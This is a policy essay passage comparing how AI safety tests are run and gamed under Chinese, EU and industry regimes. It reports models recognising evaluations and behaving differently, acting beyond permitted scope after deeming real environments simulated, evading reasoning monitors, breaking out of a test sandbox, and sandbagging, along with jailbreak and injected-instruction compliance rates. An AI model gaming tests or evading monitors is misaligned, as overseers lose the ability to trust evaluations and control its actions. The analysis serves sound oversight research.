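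An outside evaluator had already declined to issue any assessment of another frontier model, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable, according to a 2026 Anthropic report cited by Heidari and colleagues. This outcome would be awkward for a common mandated test, because the law would require a verdict and the evaluator would say it had none.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to highlights quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The new model did about as well as the earlier one on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these reports in detail, reads the similar scores as a loss of ground because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.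 The scores fit that prediction no better than they fit a model that hasn't changed much.

OpenAI suggests that when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, the results can be treated much like those of a contaminated test. The comparison is fair, but writing new questions is not enough to repair this kind of test, because the model may recognise those as test questions too.

### Would a published test be easier to recognise?

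There are good reasons to expect AI models to recognise a public test. The test gets into training data along with the papers, news stories and forum threads about it. A model could learn from these what the test is like, what it is for and how a good model is supposed to respond, even if it never saw any of the questions. A test required by law would attract more of this writing than any research benchmark does. If regulators also kept the format constant, the test would be even easier to recognise.

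That argument is mostly inference. The direct evidence shows that models recognise tests, but not that publication helps them do so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 was shown records of tests. It could pick out those that checked its behaviour, and it often identified their exact purpose. It might have learnt to do this from text about such tests, or the tests might have been obvious.

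The closest thing to direct evidence is a study by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently during tests, partly by using documents that said a certain cue always meant an evaluation. So a model can learn from written descriptions what a test looks like. But the researchers wrote those documents for that purpose and followed them with further training, which is a much stronger influence than a government website would have.

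It is hard to tell from outside whether an AI model recognised a test, as the case of GPT-6 Astra shows. In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critic guesses that Astra may have seen a paper about one of the tests used on it, because the paper came out before Astra's training data ended. The critic thinks it unlikely that Astra trained on the test questions themselves, though some of them are public.

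Models can also recognise unpublished tests. Britain's AISI built a new test for Astra that simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. Keeping the questions unpublished did not prevent this, because the setting itself revealed that it was a test.

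Researchers could measure the effect of publication the way Zhang and colleagues checked for memorised maths answers. They would write two matched sets of safety tests, publish one and keep the other private. A year or two later, they would compare how often new models recognised each set. If the models recognised the published set more often, the difference would show how much publication had increased recognition.

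### Nobody wrote the detection code

Engineers at Volkswagen deliberately wrote software to detect the emissions test. Investigators could find the code, and courts could punish the people responsible. An AI model may learn to recognise a test without anyone at the company that built it wanting it to.

Heidari and colleagues found signs of this in Olmo 3, whose makers publish versions from each stage of training. Their probe could already separate test questions from real conversations in the base model, which had only been trained to predict text. The separation became clearer after the model was trained on example answers, and changed little after that. This is perhaps unsurprising, since exam questions don't read like a request for help with a letter to a landlord, and a good predictor of text will pick up the difference.

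Recognising a test is harmless unless the model behaves better because of it, which later training may encourage. Developers use automatic graders to reward models, and a model that reasons about what the grader will reward may earn more. OpenAI reports that such reasoning rose slightly during Astra's training, though the amount varied with the training data.

A law against defeat devices would therefore be hard to apply to AI. There may be no code to find and no guilty engineer, and a developer could truthfully say that it never intended the behaviour. It would be more practical to limit the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, as Mock proposed for fuel, and to hold the developer responsible for exceeding the limit whatever the cause.

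If a Volkswagen's software had mistaken an ordinary drive for a test, the car would have run cleaner, but a model that mistakes reality for a test may decide that its actions have no consequences. According to OpenAI's account of AISI's work, other companies' models had wrongly stated in earlier security incidents that parts of a real environment were simulated, and had then acted outside their permitted scope. When Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet, AISI couldn't yet tell how much Astra's suspicion that they were fake had influenced it. Trying to make a model less worried about tests could therefore be safer than teaching it to look for them, but the effect on behaviour is still uncertain.

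### Realistic tests and monitoring in use

Carmakers' experience suggests addressing this problem by making the test resemble ordinary use and continuing to measure after the product is on sale. OpenAI does a version of both.

For the first, it took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, which the new model then carried out with simulated tools. Astra took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases, far below the rates in Apollo's tests. The tasks were very different from Apollo's, however, so their realism may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

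The lower rate also let OpenAI check whether awareness explained the improvement. On tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, compared with 53 per cent fewer across all tasks. That is encouraging, though it can't rule out awareness that the models didn't put into words.

The simulation wasn't perfect. When GPT-5.6 Sol compared each simulated result with the original, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6 per cent of the time, where a perfect imitation would have reached 50. Astra mentioned being tested 9.6 per cent of the time, against 2.8 per cent for its predecessor on the same tasks. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and the company warns that the results are a weaker guide to how the model behaves for outside customers. Tests of plug-in hybrids had the same problem, because regulators misjudged what owners would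 do.

This kind of test would be difficult to publish as a national standard because it depends on private conversations, and each company's customers use its models for different things. A regulator could standardise the method and let each developer supply its own recent tasks, just as the road test for cars sets the conditions without fixing the route. Developers would then have to show that they hadn't picked easy tasks.

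Monitoring in use avoids the question of whether a test is realistic, because the use is real. OpenAI now monitors for misbehaviour whenever Astra uses tools for an outside customer. This can catch problems that no test included, but only after people have started using the model. That delay is tolerable for exhaust, because the harm comes from millions of cars over many years and a recall can prevent most of it. It would be much less tolerable for a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, because the first failure might do the serious harm.

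AI monitoring also has a weakness that the equipment in California didn't have. The researchers there measured the exhaust gas directly. AI monitors read a model's actions, but to tell a deliberate mistake from an honest one, or deliberate underperformance from a lack of skill, they often rely on the model's written reasoning, which it may be able to control. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to try. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), AISI reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

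## China's national standard for testing chatbots

China requires companies to test a chatbot for safety before they offer it to the public, and publishes a standard for the tests. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025, trans. Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University). The standard gives every company the same list of risks and the same pass marks, but each company writes its own test questions.

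### Thirty-one risks

The standard sorts the risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region of origin, gender, age or health | 50 |
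| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, answers that don't help the user | 20 |

Many of these risks would worry regulators in any country. But CSET's introduction to a 2024 draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, described the draft as mainly targeting content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and bullying to criticism of the party's monopoly on power.

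The list of 31 risks doesn't mention hacking or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which come first in Senator Cantwell's proposed American standards. A request for a nerve agent recipe would probably count as promoting terrorism or as illegal content, but a company could fill its question bank without including one. The standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. That document told companies to watch for AI that could write malware, help create biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy itself. But it set no questions or pass mark for these dangers, and the 2025 standard omits the clause.

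Some Chinese developers do work on such dangers. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that sixteen companies announced safety commitments around the start of 2025, much like those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul the year before. But those commitments are separate from the standard.

### Three question banks

A company needs at least 2,000 questions that test whether the model produces unsafe content. They must cover all 31 risks and every language and medium the service offers. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870.

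A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. A third bank holds at least 500 questions that it should answer, many of them on sensitive but permitted subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The company must update the banks at least once a month, far more often than most public safety benchmarks are updated.

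An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the first bank. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks, both when people check them and when software does. The assessor also draws at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions drawn from the second bank and no more than 5 per cent of those drawn from the third. The main text makes the 90 per cent threshold a requirement. The two refusal thresholds appear only in Appendix B, which is "for Reference", although TC260's 2024 document made them requirements.

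The 90 per cent mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass while doing very badly on some of them. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on each of three risks. A model that answered all 150 of those unsafely and everything else safely would score about 92.5 per cent. This can give developers a reason to neglect the risks their models handle worst, much as English schools had a reason to neglect pupils far below level 4.

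The drafters also suggest using a bank of test questions to improve the model, then testing it again. The bank has a separate name, but nothing in the standard stops a company from using the same questions for training and grading. Such training is an approved method under the standard, and assessors look for records of it as one sign that a company is complying.

Training a model on the test questions may well make it safer, especially if the company keeps adding new kinds of question. But the model's score is weak evidence of safety, because the company wrote the questions, may have trained the model on them, and may have marked the answers. Under the 2024 rules, the company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it did the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legality had to sign the report.

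Companies including DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud also helped draft the standard, along with universities and state bodies. The companies know what is technically feasible, but they have an interest in pass marks that their own models can reach.

### How far luck can help

Suppose a model's true refusal rate on questions it should refuse is 93 per cent, two points below the 95 per cent pass mark. If an assessor draws 300 of these questions, the model must refuse at least 285 to pass. It would refuse 279 on average, but samples vary, and the binomial formula gives the model about a 10 per cent chance of reaching 285. With five independent tries, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or roughly 40 per cent.

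The tries are independent only if each one uses new questions. Repeated samples of 300 from the same bank of 500 would overlap heavily, so the chance of passing at least once would rise more slowly with additional tries. But the standard doesn't limit the number of tries, so a company testing its own model could keep drawing samples until the model passed.

A company's model can also fail through bad luck. A model that refuses exactly 95 per cent of such questions would fail a single test more than four times in ten, while one that refuses 97 per cent would fail about twice in 100. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of error. With 3,000 questions instead of 300, the model that refuses 93 per cent would almost never pass.

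### How a recommendation becomes a requirement

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies are formally free to ignore. Its force comes from China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes all ordinary public chatbots. Under TC260's 2024 document, companies were to follow its assessment rules when they filed and submit the report. A company could use other safety measures, but had to prove that they worked equally well. The introduction to the 2025 standard also lists filing among the standard's purposes.

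Scholars have disagreed about whether this is simple registration or a licence. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, drew on interviews in 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. Registering an older kind of system, such as a recommendation algorithm, was largely a formality. For a public chatbot, registration was in effect a licence, because officials tested the model before launch, sometimes over several rounds, and could keep it offline until they were satisfied.

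Singer and Sheehan report 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of recent approvals. Another 955 products had gone through a simpler local registration, without submitting their own safety assessment report, because they use an already approved model.

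### The regulator's own test

Officials use the company's results but also test the model themselves. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a filing guide for local companies, describes the process. The company submits its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and two kinds of test account, one with its added content filters and one without. The provincial regulator checks the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the central regulator does its own technical review. A company that fails at the provincial stage revises its documents or adjusts its model and reapplies.

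The two kinds of account let officials check whether safe answers come from the model itself or from the filters. This matters because the 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before filtering.

The regulator doesn't publish its questions, so a company faces a hidden test as well as the one it writes itself. Some of the lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced its testing, but didn't say to whom. Every insider Bit Wise spoke to expected the tests to concentrate on content control. Singer and Sheehan likewise describe audits focused on getting "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions.

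*Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a post hostile to the policy on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a July 2024 Financial Times report on one such audit. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special team from the CAC worked in the conference room at the company's office. The company failed the first time without a clear reason and asked its peers for advice. It passed the second time, after "a bit of guessing and adjusting", but the process took months.

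Secrecy makes it harder to coach a model, but also harder for an honest company to find out what was unsafe about it. Each failed attempt still reveals something about the test. As one of the lawyers told Bit Wise, a company can't really fail for good, because it can adjust its model and try again.

### Coaching agencies

The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that specialised agencies were helping AI companies pass the test. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, a summary of that report, describes a "cottage industry" that works like test-preparation services for students. The summary refers to a single exam of 2,000 questions, but the standard requires each company to build a bank of at least 2,000. More than a year earlier, the Financial Times had quoted staff at groups that helped companies through the process.

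An agency that has worked with twenty companies could learn far more about the regulator's hidden questions than any one of them. It could also help a small company with the paperwork, which may be heavy. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* cites a July 2024 report in the Journal that the regulator was telling companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. Those numbers are at least ten times the written minimums. About half of the questions the model would decline concerned political ideology and criticism of the party.

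The existence of these agencies shows that companies find the test worth preparing for, but not that their scores are inflated. Measuring inflation would require giving an audit test to coached and uncoached models.

### The cap on refusals

A chatbot can pass a refusal test most easily by refusing every question. Chinese chatbots never did that, but in 2024 users complained that they couldn't get answers to political questions. Baidu's chatbot told them to try a different question, and Alibaba's said it hadn't yet learned how to answer. Some companies made their models reject any question about President Xi Jinping.

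The Financial Times reported that by then the regulator had limited how many questions a model could decline during testing. This is why there is a bank of questions that a model should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. The cap is a sensible fix that other regulators could copy.

But the cap is only as useful as the questions used to test it, and each company chooses its own. Pan and Xu report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that DeepSeek, which passed through this system, refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong were the cause. A company is unlikely to include a question like that in its own question bank.

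A chatbot's behaviour may also change after the test. A developer in Shanghai told the Financial Times that models have to respond during testing but that nobody is watching once they go live. This is one person's account, and Bit Wise's sources said the regulator stays in contact with companies after launch. If the developer is right, people would be deliberately changing how a model behaves once testing ends, as software did in Volkswagen's diesels.

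### Political control and other kinds of safety

If the test caused narrowing, Chinese models would be expected to be strict on the political topics officials check and weaker on the dangers they check less. Studies of the two subjects roughly fit this pattern, but no study has tested both on the same models under the same conditions.

In a 2026 paper in PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, and some were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

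Chinese training data, from which censors had already removed much of the political content, is a poor explanation for the difference. If it were the cause, the Chinese models should have answered freely in English, but they refused many of the questions in English too. The difference between the countries was much larger than the difference between the languages. Weaker technology is also a poor explanation, because the difference between the countries shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only one of the four released before the 2023 rules took effect.

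Pan and Xu warn that this does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, for example, originated at a university, which may explain its openness. Both declare that they own shares in American technology companies and say that this did not influence the work.

Evidence on other dangers comes mostly from tests of DeepSeek. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. In a separate test, software agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI also found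 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models.

The security company Cisco had published a worse result in January 2025. Its researchers used an automated jailbreak on 50 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark with public questions, and DeepSeek R1 complied with all of them. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26 per cent.

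Both evaluators had interests in the outcome. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American AI and used the report to warn against relying on foreign models. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems from attack. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but they affected which models the evaluators chose to test and how they presented the results.

There are also other explanations for the weak safeguards. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model that anyone can download, complied with 96 per cent of the requests in Cisco's test, almost as many as DeepSeek, so a developer's priorities may matter more than its country. DeepSeek was also a young company with less experience of safety work than OpenAI or Anthropic. And CAISI tested with jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests and which the Chinese standard barely covers. The standard calls for companies to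 refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal content, and to monitor for malicious inputs, but it sets no pass mark for resisting those inputs.

Another explanation is that much of the protection in Chinese services is outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined five popular chatbots, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, in March 2025 for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They sent 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each, and intercepted the traffic between the browser and the company's servers. They found filters that blocked a user's question, the model's answer or the results of a web search. The question filters worked very consistently, but the answer filters did not. Sometimes nearly the whole answer reached the user's computer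 before the service withdrew it.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so it tested them without these filters. DeepSeek's researchers reported in Nature in 2025 that R1 alone was moderately safe, about level with an older version of GPT-4o, and that it did much better with the company's filters added. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but people who download the model do go without the filters that DeepSeek's website applies.

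The evidence is therefore consistent with narrowing but doesn't establish it. DeepSeek might have neglected jailbreaks even without a Chinese standard, as Meta seems to have done. A better test would compare Chinese and foreign models of similar ability on harms the standard lists, such as pornography, and on harms it doesn't, such as malware. If the Chinese models did better only on the listed harms, the standard would be a much more likely cause.

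### Signs that the rules improved safety

Some evidence supports the first half of that pattern. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that researchers outside China who had reviewed models from both countries found the Chinese ones safer in some respects, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering users towards self-harm. Matt Sheehan told the paper that some Chinese officials care deeply about AI's effects on society, especially on children, although political content comes first. He also said Chinese models could be easier to jailbreak in English. These are expert judgements, not measurements of the rules' effect.

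The rules have made companies do safety work that some would otherwise have skipped. Companies must filter their training data, build question banks, test again after important updates and give users a way to complain. CSET's translators question how far the government can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and often release new models. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials instead fear too much regulation would leave China second to the United States.

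Semafor also notes that the authorities removed nearly a million pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in three months. That figure measures enforcement, and it could rise because officials search harder or because there is more harmful content to find.

The regulator could supply much better evidence. It has tested hundreds of models with and without their filters, many of them more than once, but it publishes only the names of the services that passed. If it also published scores for each risk, before and after companies made changes, outsiders could see which kinds of safety had improved. Users could also compare chatbots, and companies might feel the pressure that league tables seem to have put on weak schools in England.

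## The European Union's code: a duty to test without a common test

The European Union standardizes even less of the testing than China does. Chinese companies write their own questions but must meet pass marks set by the state. In Europe, developers of the most capable models must test them for serious dangers, but they choose the tests and decide what result would be unacceptable.

### What the law and the code require

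The duty to test comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024. *Article 55*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has systemic risk.

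The Act doesn't supply the standardised protocols. Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice until Europe's standards bodies publish an official standard. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025.

The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four dangers that every covered developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each danger, the developer must run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, including some open-ended testing for surprises. The chapter suggests methods, such as benchmarks, red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but leaves the choice to the developer.

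The code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. The companies therefore help to set the level they have to exceed.

The chapter is more specific about how to run a test. Developers must try to bring out a model's full abilities, at least as well as a likely attacker could, and must reduce the risk that the model underperforms on purpose. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. Apollo Research had far less time with GPT-6 Astra, three days, but this doesn't prove a breach because the 20-day figure is only an example.

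Two passages in the code deal with training on test data. One mentions keeping test data out of training, for instance by respecting canary strings, as a way to show a result is valid. In the other, developers promise not to train, without permission, on the questions or answers from tests that outside evaluators run after a model's release.

The code sets no pass mark, and each developer defines its own risk levels, which must be measurable and include at least one the model hasn't reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had already left out performance indicators and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

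Before releasing a model, the developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report must include every evaluation result relevant to the risks, the scoring method, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. Developers must keep a record of why they chose their methods and show it to the AI Office on request, but the public gets a summary at most.

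### Who signed, and what Brussels can enforce

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code could hold back AI innovation in Europe, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Companies that don't sign are still bound by the Act and must show they comply in some other way.

Article 55 gives companies that follow an official European standard a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they are obeying the law. CSET overstates the protection when it says that signing the code brings this presumption, because a code is only a means of demonstrating compliance.

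The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to make changes and impose fines, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

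The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that later amendments, called the AI Omnibus, delayed the Act's rules for certain "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027, and for those built into regulated products until August 2028. Enforcement against developers of the most capable models began on schedule.

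The Office may struggle to use its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, had already complained that the EU learnt from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face.

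### What developers leave out

A company's report on a new model can run to hundreds of pages and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret a score. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) collected examples in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. In some reports, companies claim that a model beats the average human without saying which humans took the test. In others, they give results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

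Companies also alter published tests. To test its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, so it was probably an improvement. But a score on the new version can't be compared with another company's score on the original, even though both appear under the same name.

The number of attempts can matter even more. In its comparison of company reports with the code, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave "pass@5" results for some of its weapons-related tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pass@5 usually counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on each attempt. It will score about 30 per cent with one attempt per task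 and about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵) with five. Both figures are correct, and the second may be a better guide to what a patient attacker could achieve. But a reader who compared one company's single-attempt score with another's pass@5 score would think that two identical models were very different.

There is less evidence that companies deliberately select flattering safety results. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from general capability testing in which companies tried several versions of a model on a benchmark, or compared their model with rivals' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues say only that similar problems might arise in safety testing.

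All these examples date from before the AI Office could enforce anything. Reports may have improved since then, but the full versions go to the Office rather than the public, so outsiders can't easily check.

### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a checklist for public reports, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers, where experts agree more about what would be alarming than for many other risks.

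A report that follows the checklist describes the threat the test is meant to detect and gives a sample question with the model's response. It states how many questions the test had, who or what graded the answers, and how often the graders agreed. It identifies the exact model version and any active safeguards. It also gives the number of runs, the uncertainty in the score, and either a human result for comparison or a reason for not having one.

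The last part of the checklist covers the conclusions and would do the most to prevent gaming. The company should say what result would prove its conclusion wrong and whether it committed to this before testing. A company that announced in advance that 50 per cent would be dangerous can't easily decide, after scoring 55, that the real threshold is 60. The report should also mention any notable disagreements about the results and say how long staff had to interpret them before release.

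Some details could help someone build a weapon. The developer would leave these out of the public report and show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would add a statement to the report.

European law already requires companies to give the AI Office much of the information on the STREAM checklist, and STREAM would make it public. But the checklist assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a company could do well on it by describing a poor test in full.

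### How far popular benchmarks miss the listed dangers

If developers may choose any test, they might be tempted to use the benchmarks they already run. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well such benchmarks cover the dangers in the European code. They reviewed the public documents of five large developers to find the most widely used benchmarks, and left out those that test only skills such as programming or arithmetic. They chose five of the rest and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions.

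The researchers then sorted the questions by what each one tests, using the code's lists of capabilities and tendencies that could make a model dangerous. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and three language models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers used it to label the whole collection, allowing more than one category per question.

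| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Ability to act autonomously | 5 |
| Ability to evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research | 0 |

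Even the large numbers overstate the coverage. Most of the questions in the first row come from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, because the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as making something up. They counted 844 questions across the six benchmarks as relevant to loss of control, but 813 of these were about a model's alignment with human intentions. Most of those 813 tested knowledge of ethical theories, and a model could answer them all correctly and still resist being switched off.

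The small numbers are less certain than they look. If only 48 of nearly 195,000 questions concern cyberattacks or weapons, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so the check against human experts provides little evidence of how well Gemini recognises such questions. The total for MMLU also appears to include about 100,000 practice questions that come with the benchmark but aren't in the test. Neither problem is likely to change the overall conclusion, since nobody designed these six benchmarks to measure whether a model can escape human control.

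The larger limitation is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues did not count the specialised tests of dangerous capabilities that developers also use, many of which are confidential. Their survey of company documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, but these were not among the six benchmarks. Some developers therefore do test for these dangers, but the zeros mean that a developer couldn't meet its European duty by running the most popular public benchmarks, and that outsiders have no familiar public score for comparing companies on the worst risks.

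### How quickly a test goes out of date

The best argument for leaving the choice open is that any test written into law may soon be useless. Britain's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability by letting models attack simulated company networks. No model had taken over even its small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into that network.

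The test conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra could do the same to a well-guarded company. But the institute can no longer use its hardest network to tell which of these two models is the better hacker, and its small network had become too easy even sooner.

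If a law passed in April had made the small network the required test and banned any model that could take it over, by December it might have banned every leading model, however good its safeguards. If the law had only required developers to publish their results, they would all have published the same result, and people would soon have stopped paying attention, as Leicht said they had with earlier warnings.

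European standards take longer to write than it took to defeat these networks. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it made the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of supporting tools such as standards, and allowed a delay of up to 16 months. That delay alone is twice the time between the institute's two results. Standards for high-risk systems cover different products from frontier models, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how long an official standard under Article 55 would take.

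The code avoids this problem by referring to the state of the art instead of naming a test. Developers must update their reports when better evaluation methods appear, or when something undermines the tests they used. They must usually do so at least every six months for their most capable models. The text could still go out of date, and the experts who led its drafting recommended reviewing it about every two years.

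### Setting their own exam

The drawback is that a company can choose a test that suits its model. Suppose a model would score 20, 30, 35, 45 and 60 per cent on five respectable hacking tests. If the company has set its danger threshold at 50 per cent, four of the five tests would make the model look safe.

The code makes this harder, because a company that ran all five tests would have to report the 60. But if the company guessed which test would produce the worst result and never ran it, it would have no such result to report. The AI Office would have to know about the missing test, ask why the company had left it out and judge whether the answer was reasonable. A unit of 36 people would have to do this for several companies and four kinds of danger, while the models kept changing.

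Outside evaluators are a partial safeguard because they can bring tests the company would not have chosen. The company still picks the evaluators, but it must explain its choice to the Office.

One exemption also gives developers a reason to prefer low scores. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a danger if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one, within a small margin, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the danger in question. The company runs these benchmarks itself. A leading developer will rarely qualify, because its new models are usually more capable than its old ones. A company further behind could avoid a lot of work if its model underperformed on these benchmarks. The exemption does not apply if the company has other grounds to think the risk has increased.

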